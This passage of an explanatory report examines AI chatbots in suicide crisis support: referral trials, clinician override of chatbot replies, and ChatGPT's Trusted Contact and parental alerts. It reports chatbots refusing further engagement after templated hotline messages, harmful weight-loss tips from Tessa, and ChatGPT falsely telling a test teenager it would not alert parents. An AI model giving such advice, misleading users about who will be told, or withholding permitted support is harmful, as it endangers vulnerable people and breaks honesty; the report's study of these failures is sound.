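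All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. Those given the control version then carried on using the app. Those given the other version were asked how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% of those who later completed the follow-up had said "very likely". Anyone who gave a different answer could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short response to each. For example, someone afraid that a helpline would send the police would read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

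The most common concern was wanting to just chat (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police to come (42.5%) and having thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). A counsellor who joins by text could suit at least some of those who just wanted to chat.

Five hours after showing the list, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra questions said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23%. Most users did not answer, and counting all of them as not having tried a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%. For every 1,000 people flagged, the intervention led to about 44 more reports of trying a service if those who didn't answer tried nothing, or about 91 more if they tried services at the same rates as those who did.

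The result relies on self-reports. Among those who told the app it was wrong to flag them, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. Perhaps many of them were in crisis after all, which would support having a clinician check a flag even when the user answers "no". But people may also have overstated their use of the services. Robert Morris, one of the researchers, co-founded Koko, a for-profit company, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

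Users also seem to have preferred texting to calling. In the control group, 14.4% reported using Crisis Text Line and 4.6% a suicide hotline, although many did not say which service they had tried. Koko's users were mostly young, and older people might choose differently. If a chatbot tells users only that phone calls get a faster answer, some who would have texted may not contact a crisis service.

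### The Dutch trial found no increase

A later trial, inspired by the one on Koko, was less encouraging. The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. Most people who take it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% of them go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already very likely to contact the helpline. All were asked to choose a reason for their reluctance. One group then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other read general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the control group clicked the link to the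 helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

The trials' results may differ because their control groups did different things. On Koko, only the intervention group had to think about whether they would use the services and what put them off. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered a question about their reluctance. Asking the question may therefore help more than the prepared answer. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their question about intentions may have affected what people did. But the trials also used different measures. The Koko trial relied on use reported hours later, while the Dutch trial recorded an immediate click. A chatbot provider could test the explanation by asking a random half of its users what puts them off, without giving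 a prepared answer.

At the end of the Dutch trial, participants saw just two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of each group clicked the helpline link. That is far more than the usual share who visit the contact page. The simple choice may also have helped, although study volunteers may be more willing to seek help.

People in both Dutch groups were most often reluctant because they did not think their problems were serious enough. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 27.7% gave a similar reason for using AI. Koko's developers left this worry off its menu because they could not tell who was mistaken and did not want to dismiss people's beliefs about their own safety. A counsellor could explore that question with Ruth.

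The measures of follow-through in these studies are not directly comparable:

| Study | What people received | What counted as follow-through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmani and colleagues | Conversations with AI, some with repeated helpline referrals | Mentioned contacting a helpline | 0 of 53 |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues, control | List of crisis services | Said they had tried one | 39.8% of those who answered, 16.1% of all |
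| Jaroszewski and colleagues, intervention | The list, a question and answers to worries | Said they had tried one | 48.9% of those who answered, 20.5% of all |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues, control | General advice and two buttons | Clicked the helpline link | 35.7% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues, intervention | Tailored message and two buttons | Clicked the helpline link | 33.1% |

Taken together, they suggest that a referral does reach some people, but that a provider should expect most users not to act on it.

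Other evidence is limited. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of a single-session intervention on social media, where platforms often respond to crisis-related searches with hotline numbers. Morris was again one of the researchers. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes the development and usability of an automated tool that addresses people's worries about services such as 988. Only three of the 24 studies in the scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* examined outreach messages to people whose online activity suggested that they were at risk.

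Reaching a counsellor doesn't guarantee further care. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites earlier research on suicidal callers whom a hotline had newly referred to mental-health services. Two to four weeks later, only 35% had made or kept an appointment.

### Would a warm handoff work better?

Many chatbots can show crisis resources, and some now let users contact a hotline from within the chat. But according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, nobody has publicly reported or independently examined whether these features get young people to use the services. Chatbot companies hold data on clicks that could partly answer this question, but those data would not show whether a counsellor responded. The paper calls for companies to work with crisis organisations to track whether referred users make contact.

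The agenda also lists two possible improvements that researchers have not yet tested in chatbots. One is to ask young people what stops them from using a service and address those obstacles, as Koko did. The other is a warm handoff, which connects a young person directly to a counsellor. Whether this improves engagement and outcomes is still an open clinical question, according to the agenda.

There is good reason to expect that connecting users directly to a counsellor would improve engagement, because it takes much less effort from them. But it could also deter some people. A teenager who fears that a counsellor will tell their parents might close the app when the connection begins, or say less to the chatbot next time. A trial should therefore count both the users who leave when they see the offer and those who reach a counsellor, and check some weeks later whether people in both groups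 are safe and still seeking help.

Crisis Text Line employees wrote the agenda. They have useful experience of the problem, but also an interest in how chatbot companies solve it, because Crisis Text Line could receive such handoffs and would have to staff them.

### The case against a templated hotline message

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, object to chatbots that give a user in crisis a standard hotline message and refuse to engage further. They argue that companies design chatbots this way largely to avoid legal liability. Users then lose support when they most need it, and some have no other help. A teenager disclosing distress for the first time may feel dismissed and be less willing to tell anyone else.

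Kaveladze and colleagues base their alternative on community helpers, or gatekeepers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to recognise a crisis, listen and connect the person to suitable help. A chatbot in this role would ask Ruth directly about her safety and respond in proportion to the risk. It would keep supporting her during the referral and help her choose a step she could manage, perhaps making a safety plan or rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would also tell her that trained people are more reliable than AI, and recommend emergency care when she needs it, even if she objects. The researchers intend this for adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards for younger children.

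The evidence supports part of this case. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey preferred a reply that acknowledged the user before giving crisis resources, and Ajmani and colleagues describe people who found repeated referrals frustrating. But the most popular reply in the survey still included standard resources, and some of Koko's users said they had used services from a list. The objection therefore applies to sending the number coldly and then ending the conversation. Kaveladze and colleagues would also keep referrals.

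A chatbot can also refuse to give someone dangerous information without refusing to talk to them. For example, it can decline to discuss methods of suicide with Ruth and still ask whether she is safe. It is unclear how often current chatbots send only a template, though typical replies in the DistressBench test were far longer than a hotline message.

The comparison with community helpers is limited because a chatbot has only the information the user gives it and cannot stay with her in person. A teacher may know which relative is safe to call, can walk a student to the counsellor's office, and will notice if the student is absent the next day. Training that works for teachers may not work for chatbots, and Kaveladze and colleagues present no trial of their proposal.

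Seven of the paper's 14 authors declare that they work for Microsoft or did while preparing the paper, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Two more work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide-prevention skills. Another has advised Koko without pay and co-founded Navi, whose products the paper does not discuss. The paper suggests protecting developers from liability if they can show that they follow agreed design guidelines, which could benefit companies such as Microsoft.

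These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though they do not refute the argument. The study by Ajmani and colleagues is not independent, because all ten of its authors also worked on this proposal.

### Could continued support delay human care?

A chatbot that comforts a user may make them feel that they have had enough help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* warns that a chatbot's empathy and validation could lead young people to put off telling a professional, parent or other trusted person while their symptoms get worse. Adolescents may be especially susceptible because they care strongly about connection and approval.

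In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, most participants had replaced some care with AI, whether or not they were currently receiving professional care. AI was the only support used by 16.3% of participants, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. People whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking, or acted like therapists, tended to rely on AI more and to use it in place of human support.

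The survey cannot show whether chatbots draw people away from human care or whether people with less human support use chatbots more. Most participants were receiving care while they used AI. In 38% of the accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected, the person went on to seek professional care or talk to someone they knew. One person described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their regular therapist in the morning.

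In the Koko trial, users could continue with the app after they saw the crisis services, and some still said they had used one of them. But no group lost access to the app, so the trial can't show whether more people would have sought help without it. Koko also connected its users with other people, which a chatbot does not.

Both sides may be right about different users. A soothing conversation could delay human help if Ruth would otherwise have woken her sister, but it might get her safely to the morning if she would otherwise have lain awake alone. A study that reports only an average could miss both effects.

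*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes giving high-risk adolescents several short surveys a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have contacted, and comparing the answers with their chatbot conversations. This would show whether human contact tends to fall after chatbot use. To test whether the chatbot causes any fall, researchers would also need to vary its replies at random. For example, all users could get immediate crisis resources and continued support, while only half also got help planning whom to contact next. Researchers could then compare how many in each group had spoken to someone within a day, and how each group was doing a month later.

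## Why should clinicians be able to override the AI?

Suppose Ruth doesn't reach a counsellor and the chatbot keeps her company until morning. It may still tell her something wrong, and she may not notice. The clinical argument for clinician override has four premises:

1. The AI makes errors that matter to the user's health.
2. A clinician can notice these errors in time.
3. In those cases, the clinician's judgement is better than the AI's.
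4. A clinician can act in the world, for example by phoning Ruth, and can answer for the outcome.

Letting clinicians correct the AI adds work without protecting anyone if the AI's errors are trivial, if nobody notices them, or if the clinician would do worse. Clinicians' ability to act is a separate reason to involve them, and it would still apply if the AI's judgment became better than theirs.

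### Errors that matter

Even chatbots built for mental health have made dangerous mistakes. The US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave harmful weight-loss tips to users with eating disorders (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*). Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance.

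These cases don't show how often such errors happen. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty asked eight mental-health workers to try Wysa, a clinical chatbot, and Replika, a companion chatbot. Each worker presented a problem from their own field, such as domestic violence, and the group judged some replies likely to cause harm. But the workers had less than two years' experience on average, and they tested the 2023 versions.

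Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the developers' rough estimate that over 90% of replies from early versions of Therabot followed best practice. Up to one in ten did not, though such a reply may still be harmless.

Users may not notice the errors. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), clients report breakthroughs with general-purpose chatbots, while clinicians who try them complain that the chatbots lack technical skill. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* warns that users can believe the software has clinical authority. Both points support having an expert check the replies, although clinicians may also object to faults that make no difference to the client.

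### When the clinician steps in

A clinician's chance of noticing an error in time depends largely on when they look. They can set limits before the conversation begins, approve a reply before the software sends it, watch the conversation live, or review it afterwards.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested having a physician approve AI-drafted messages before they are sent to patients in general medicine. They used g-AMIE, an experimental Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program checks every reply for such advice. After the interview, the software drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician edits both, then either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

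The physician can therefore correct bad advice before the patient reads it, but may not notice what the draft leaves out. In one example from the study, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. The patient also has to wait for the physician's approval. Ruth could wait until morning for advice about her antidepressant, but at 1:40 she could not wait that long for every reply.

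In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), physicians watched through screen sharing as 100 patients chatted with a related version of AMIE before urgent-care appointments in Boston. The physicians had to interrupt if they feared immediate harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, they spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

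They never had to interrupt a chat. With only 100 conversations, though, the true rate of necessary interruptions could be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded patients with mental-health complaints, so while it demonstrates a way to supervise a chatbot, it doesn't show that AI therapy is safe.

In review after the fact, the chatbot replies immediately and staff read some or all of the conversation later. They can correct advice that the user has not yet acted on and find recurring faults, but they cannot undo what the user did in the meantime.

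Clinicians and engineers can set limits in advance on what the chatbot must never do. In a trial of a generative version of Woebot, software screened the user's messages, used prepared material where it could, and filtered the model's output. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports that a review of all the generated text after the trial found no failures of these limits. Such limits work equally well at any hour, but they only stop errors that somebody foresaw.

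| Form of override | Delay | Staff cost | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | The reply waits for minutes or days | A clinician reads every draft | Bad advice before the user sees it | Omissions, and harm caused by the wait |
| Live monitoring with takeover | No wait for the reply, perhaps seconds for a correction | Up to one clinician per conversation | A conversation that is going wrong | A harmful sentence the user has already read |
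| Review after the fact | No wait for the reply, minutes to weeks for a correction | Depends on how much staff read | Recurring faults, and advice not yet acted on | Anything the user does before the review |
| Limits set in advance | Almost none | Design and testing, then little per conversation | Foreseen errors | Unforeseen errors |

A service can combine these forms. For example, g-AMIE has fixed limits during the interview and needs a physician's approval for the advice.

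### How staff supervised Therabot

The main evidence on supervised AI therapy comes from the Therabot trial, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published in March 2025. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

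After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but this figure does not subtract the improvement in the waiting-list group.

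Staff reviewed Therabot's replies after the app had sent them and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones. A separate program looked for signs of a crisis. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that when this program raised an alarm, a button flashed on the screen with links to 911, 988 and Crisis Text Line. A staff member called or texted the participant while Therabot continued the conversation.

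The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 95% of the group given the chatbot, Therabot, used it, sending an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

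That rate is low, but it includes only the errors that staff noticed and chose to correct. If each of the 15 safety interventions involved a different participant, staff had to step in for about one participant in seven.

### Why the trial does not show that Therabot is safe alone

The trial compared people who had both Therabot and its staff with people who had neither. It is good evidence that the combination helps more than a waiting list, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had been reading the conversations.

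If Therabot gives someone bad advice about medication and a staff member phones to correct it before he acts on it, the trial records no injury. Without the call, he might have ignored the advice or stopped taking a drug he needed. A learner driver whose instructor had to brake 28 times hasn't shown that she can drive alone, even if she never crashed. Likewise, a trial without injuries doesn't show that Therabot is safe without staff who can step in.

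Later papers can easily lose this distinction. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 pilot of a chatbot for group therapy, cites the Therabot trial as having noted no adverse events. That may be correct under a formal definition, but it omits that staff stepped in 28 times. In the student pilot, therapists could also monitor the exchanges, and the software was set to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for human follow-up. No alerts occurred, so the pilot did not test how well the therapists would respond to one.

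The Therabot trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. A public app would attract some of these people. Even with these exclusions, participants expressed suicidal thoughts during the trial.

None of this shows that Therabot would be dangerous without supervision. Perhaps most of the 28 incidents would have ended harmlessly without intervention. Independent clinicians could judge how serious each incident might have become. Researchers could then randomly assign low-risk users to immediate or next-morning review, while still responding immediately to any crisis. If outcomes were the same in both groups, they could cautiously reduce supervision further.

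Dartmouth quotes Heinz as saying that no generative AI is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly right away.

### Tired reviewers and false alarms

Reading every reply is monotonous. At Therabot's rate of correction, someone who read a reply every ten seconds would find one to correct about every five and a half hours. The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that people struggle to sustain attention and are prone to fatigue, so a clinician who has approved 1,900 harmless replies may well skim the next hundred.

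A service can reduce how much clinicians have to read by using software to select which conversations they see, but clinicians then have to deal with false alarms. Staff who receive many false alarms may begin to dismiss alerts too quickly, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

False alarms can easily make up most of a chatbot's safety alerts, as Spring Health's pilot of its own chatbot shows. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, in which 125 adults were given the chatbot for two weeks in late 2025. Software monitored the conversations for possible harm to the user or others and alerted clinicians, who had to review each alert within two hours and decide whether to phone. The clinicians reviewed all ten alerts on time, and none met the threshold for a call. The five alerts about self-harm came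 from people who mentioned a death or felt like a burden but did not express suicidal thoughts.

The developers had deliberately made the software sensitive. They had also excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, which made real emergencies less likely. The pilot shows that clinicians can review a few alerts on time, but ten alerts are too few to tire anyone, so it does not show whether they would still read carefully after a thousand false ones. Two hours would also be far too long if Ruth were in immediate danger.

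Clinicians may also defer to the software. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a warning about "automation bias", in which clinicians place undue trust in an AI's recommendation. If the software labels Ruth's message from the evening before "low risk", a busy clinician may agree without reading it. The service would then appear to have a second opinion, although the clinician had not assessed the message independently.

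Neither Barron nor Levenson gives measurements from clinicians who supervise therapy chatbots, so the size of these effects is uncertain. A provider can measure them by adding invented conversations with known errors to the review queue and counting how many of the errors its clinicians catch. It can reduce deference by hiding the software's rating until the clinician has recorded their own.

### Is the clinician's judgement better?

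Override helps if clinicians improve the replies they change, which depends on how often they change one that was already good. They can improve those replies without being better than the AI at everything.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI replies are bad, and a clinician corrects 80% of the bad ones but also wrongly changes 5% of the good ones. She fixes 40 replies and spoils about 48. If she wrongly changed only 1% of the good replies, she would spoil about ten. These numbers are invented, and fixing a dangerous reply may be worth spoiling several good ones. Still, the example shows why a skilled clinician should intervene only when she has a clear reason.

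Barron says a psychiatrist's trained judgement includes sensitivity to tone of voice, body language and a patient's emotional state. A clinician reading a transcript can't observe any of these, but she may still know Ruth's history or recognise that a sentence is out of character. If she is unsure, she can phone Ruth. The clinicians who tested VERA-MH mostly agreed with one another, but their disagreements were often extreme, so a second reviewer may be useful in difficult cases.

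Studies in general medicine have found mixed results when comparing clinicians with AI. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues had evaluators compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which. The evaluators rated the overall quality as similar but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so they may have benefited from the AI's work or repeated its mistakes.

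Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians in 60 simulated cases. All interviewed actors under the same restrictions, and experienced physicians then reviewed their work. The final decisions were better when g-AMIE had done the interview. The researchers caution that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who do not normally work this way. The result supports dividing the work between AI and physicians, but it does not suggest that a human will do every part better.

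### Someone who can act and answer for the outcome

A clinician can phone Ruth, arrange an appointment or contact her usual doctor, which is useful even if the chatbot has judged her situation perfectly. But the clinician needs to know who and where she is, and Ruth has to respond. Therabot's staff could not count on participants answering the phone, which is one reason the developers let the chatbot keep talking.

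A licensed clinician can also be accountable in a way that software cannot. In the g-AMIE design, the overseeing physician takes responsibility for the advice and can edit it or refuse to send it. This arrangement makes sense only if the physician has time to read the advice. A clinician formally responsible for 1,600 conversations that she can't read would be blamed for errors she couldn't prevent. The provider would be responsible in practice, because it decided how many conversations to give her.

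### Too few clinicians

Jacobson estimates, according to Dartmouth, that the United States has 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If each of them used a chatbot as much as participants used Therabot, and the provider spent ten seconds on each reply, reading everything would take about 1,160 hours, or 29 full-time weeks. Watching the same conversations live, one at a time, would take nearly 10,000 hours, because participants used Therabot for about six hours each.

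Commercial services are already much larger than the trials. Grow Therapy (2026) states that nearly 80,000 clients have used "coach", its chatbot that supports them between therapy sessions and keeps them connected to their provider. If staff had to intervene as often as they did for Therabot, they would step in about 21,000 times for 80,000 users over a similar period. The real number could be much higher or lower because the product and its users are different.

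The shortage of clinicians is a strong objection to having them read every conversation, but a weaker one to letting them override the AI. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest using filters and risk classifiers to select conversations for human review. Clinicians would then depend on the classifier to find the AI's errors, so they should also read a random sample of the conversations the classifier passed as safe.

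A provider that can't afford even this could limit its chatbot to low-risk functions, such as general information about sleep. The shortage does not make unsupervised treatment safe, although for some people the realistic alternative is no treatment.

### Would users say less if someone were watching?

Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person. Graupensperger and colleagues report that participants in the Spring Health pilot generally found it easier to be open and honest with the chatbot than with a human therapist. Jacobson believes people felt comfortable with Therabot because it would not judge them. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite a small study in which people opened up more when they thought they were talking to a computer.

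If Ruth knew that a clinician might read her messages, she might leave out the thoughts that most need attention. The clinician would then have less information, and supervision could make the service less safe for her.

The evidence so far does not settle whether monitoring makes users less open. Therabot's users reported a bond with it comparable to the one patients report with therapists, even though staff were reviewing its replies. Spring Health's participants also found the chatbot easy to be honest with while software monitored their conversations and clinicians read the flagged ones. But both groups had volunteered for research, so people who disliked being monitored may have stayed away. A fair test would randomly assign users to have clinicians read either all their conversations or only flagged ones, tell them which, and compare what they disclose.

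Secret monitoring would avoid the problem only until users found out. It is better to keep the advance warning and limit access to the staff who need it.

### Must a human always be in the loop?

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences put this question to six experts and published their separate answers rather than a joint verdict.

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, says a human must always be in the loop. He argues that AI has not been shown to evaluate its own workings without bias, so experts outside the system must assess its results. He also says AI should assist clinical judgement and never operate independently of it. Possible bias is a good reason for independent evaluation, but it does not by itself mean that every conversation needs a clinician.

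Jacobson thinks human oversight is needed for now because no generative AI can yet treat diagnosed conditions safely on its own. He thinks the amount of oversight should depend on the evidence that a tool is safe and effective, and he wants regulators to set the requirements and check compliance through audits and mandatory reporting. His position carries some weight because Therabot, which he helped develop, would be much cheaper to run without supervision.

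Barron would decide task by task, comparing the AI with how people do the same job. Hank Greely, a law professor, also says it depends, and he puts the burden of proof on those who promote the AI. If they can show the AI works at least as well alone for certain patients and treatments, he would not require a human in its direct use. He accepts that human involvement might sometimes make care worse. He would still have humans decide whether and how to use AI.

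Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot's maker, takes no definite position but notes that leading professional bodies are calling for a human in the loop. At a minimum, she wants chatbots to have clear protocols for crises, and companies to monitor whether performance changes over time and publish summaries of the results.

The main disagreement is therefore over Kleinman's view that a clinician should "always" be in the loop. Jacobson and Greely would both let evidence change that requirement, but they agree the evidence is not yet good enough. Their approach seems more reasonable, because a permanent rule would keep a clinician in the loop even if trials showed that patients did better without one.

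Levenson accepts human oversight as an early precaution, but warns against judging AI by its worst cases alone. Chatbots will fail to detect the danger before some users harm themselves or others, and he wants researchers to compare how often this happens with AI and with human therapists. He also asks whether a bot should always be involved when a human provides the therapy. Few therapists have a supervisor check their work after training, and software might one day review recordings of their sessions for signs of suicide risk that they missed.

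## When may other people be alerted?

A clinician who reads Ruth's message and can't reach her by phone may want to call someone else. A company with no clinicians may also want to alert someone. Either would be sharing what Ruth confided to software with a person she did not ask for that night.

### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May 2026, lets an adult choose in advance whom it may alert. Ruth can name only one person, and if her sister declines the invitation or doesn't answer within a week, Ruth can ask someone else. Once her sister has accepted, if software flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns Ruth and trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, her sister gets a brief message without a transcript.

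According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, nobody reviews Ruth's conversation and no alert goes out unless ChatGPT warns her first. At this point, ChatGPT informs her but does not ask whether she agrees.

The reviewer never speaks to Ruth, so they can't ask whether she is safe or whether she and her sister quarrelled last week. They judge from the text and then leave the matter to a relative. If the software flags Ruth's message at 1:40 and the review takes the full hour, the alert goes out at 2:40, and the first person to talk to Ruth is her sister, once she wakes up. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service and warns users not to rely on it alone.

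Leaving out the transcript only partly protects Ruth's privacy, because the alert still reveals what she may most want to hide. Without the transcript, her sister also has little idea how urgent the danger is. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the sister to ask plainly about suicidal thoughts, help Ruth contact a helpline or professional, and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. If she can't reach Ruth, she might contact someone else who could check on her. OpenAI adds that she is not solely responsible for Ruth's safety. Even so, an untrained relative may have to decide whether to call an ambulance.

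### Who has signed up?

OpenAI has not told the public how many people have named a contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards. Its spokesperson said only that the company had seen "good adoption", according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or a colleague who opened a new account. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature doesn't yet work by voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who seem suicidal.

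A crisis is a bad time to sign up because the contact has to accept first. If Ruth named her sister at 1:40, the invitation would probably go unread until morning. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. She also pointed out in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that an invitation the contact doesn't accept can itself cause stress.

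The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with members of peer-support groups who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. The participants liked the idea of choosing in advance, while they were thinking clearly, who could be alerted. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, since many of them believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore suit people who have already been through a crisis better than people who are hiding their first one.

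### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 at 29, more than a year before Trusted Contact existed. She had set up ChatGPT to act as her therapist and told it about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, best friend and human therapist. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of the 988 crisis line. MPR News reports that it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her family learned of the conversations months after her death.

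An alert could have told someone close to her. She had moved in with her parents, who were already helping her find care. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her parents might have asked her directly about suicide, or spoken to her therapist, who could have assessed the danger. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes her daughter would have told the people around her more if she had not had the chatbot.

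Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved Reiley's daughter. She would have had to name someone who agreed to be her contact, the software and reviewers would have had to recognise the danger, and an honest conversation would have had to follow. *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), a response to Reiley's essay about her daughter, describes how its writer deliberately hid suicidal intentions from family at 25. Someone equally determined to hide them might never name a contact, or might stop confiding in ChatGPT once it mentioned one.

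Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes and editing her résumé, so an early invitation to name a contact might have reached her at a calmer moment. This supports Wilcox's advice. Whiteside, who read the chat log for NPR, noticed that ChatGPT also missed a chance to help without alerting anyone. It did not explore why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, or help her find a way to do it.

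### Alerts to parents

For users aged 13 to 17, OpenAI alerts a parent or guardian instead. Both the teenager and the parent must agree to link their accounts (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts are then on by default, trained reviewers check each case, and the parent can't read the conversations. Either side can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. The steps OpenAI lists do not include the advance warning that adults get. In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders to the existing ones about self-harm.

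Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that no parent account received any of these alerts in tests between July and September 2026. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account. They explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

Four alerts did arrive during wider tests that ran for weeks. Two came before the August update, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two later alerts came within an hour but didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened that evening or the day before.

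OpenAI disputes the results. It told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. A new link can take several hours because the company checks the adult's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong person, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts that sent no alerts had passed the three-hour mark, so the delay could explain some of the failures but probably not all. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also mentioned a possible technical fault.

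Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. That is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts also had paid subscriptions and older links, while the new accounts were free. Four alerts are too few to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how many it later finds it missed. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* either asks about each of these figures or lists it as unknown.

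The tests also found a problem with consent. On one linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were on. A real teenager could confide something because of that promise and then learn that a parent had been alerted. As with the status messages during a handoff, ordinary software should use the account's settings to state whether parents may be alerted, so that the language model can't invent an answer.

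Other companies use different triggers. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that Meta's Instagram alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide. Requiring repetition should reduce false alarms, but it would miss someone who searches only once. Common Sense Media found that some mental-health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, and a call is more likely than an email to wake a sleeping parent.

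OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and considers this better than staying silent. In a safe home, a false alarm may lead only to an awkward conversation. But after repeated false alarms, a parent could start ignoring them, and a teenager who had to explain an innocent message may confide less afterwards.

### Police and therapists

None of these alerts sends an ambulance. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, said the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy, but might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes notifying the police about an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* went slightly further for teenagers. It said the company was working out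 when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent, so the procedure was planned but not yet in place.

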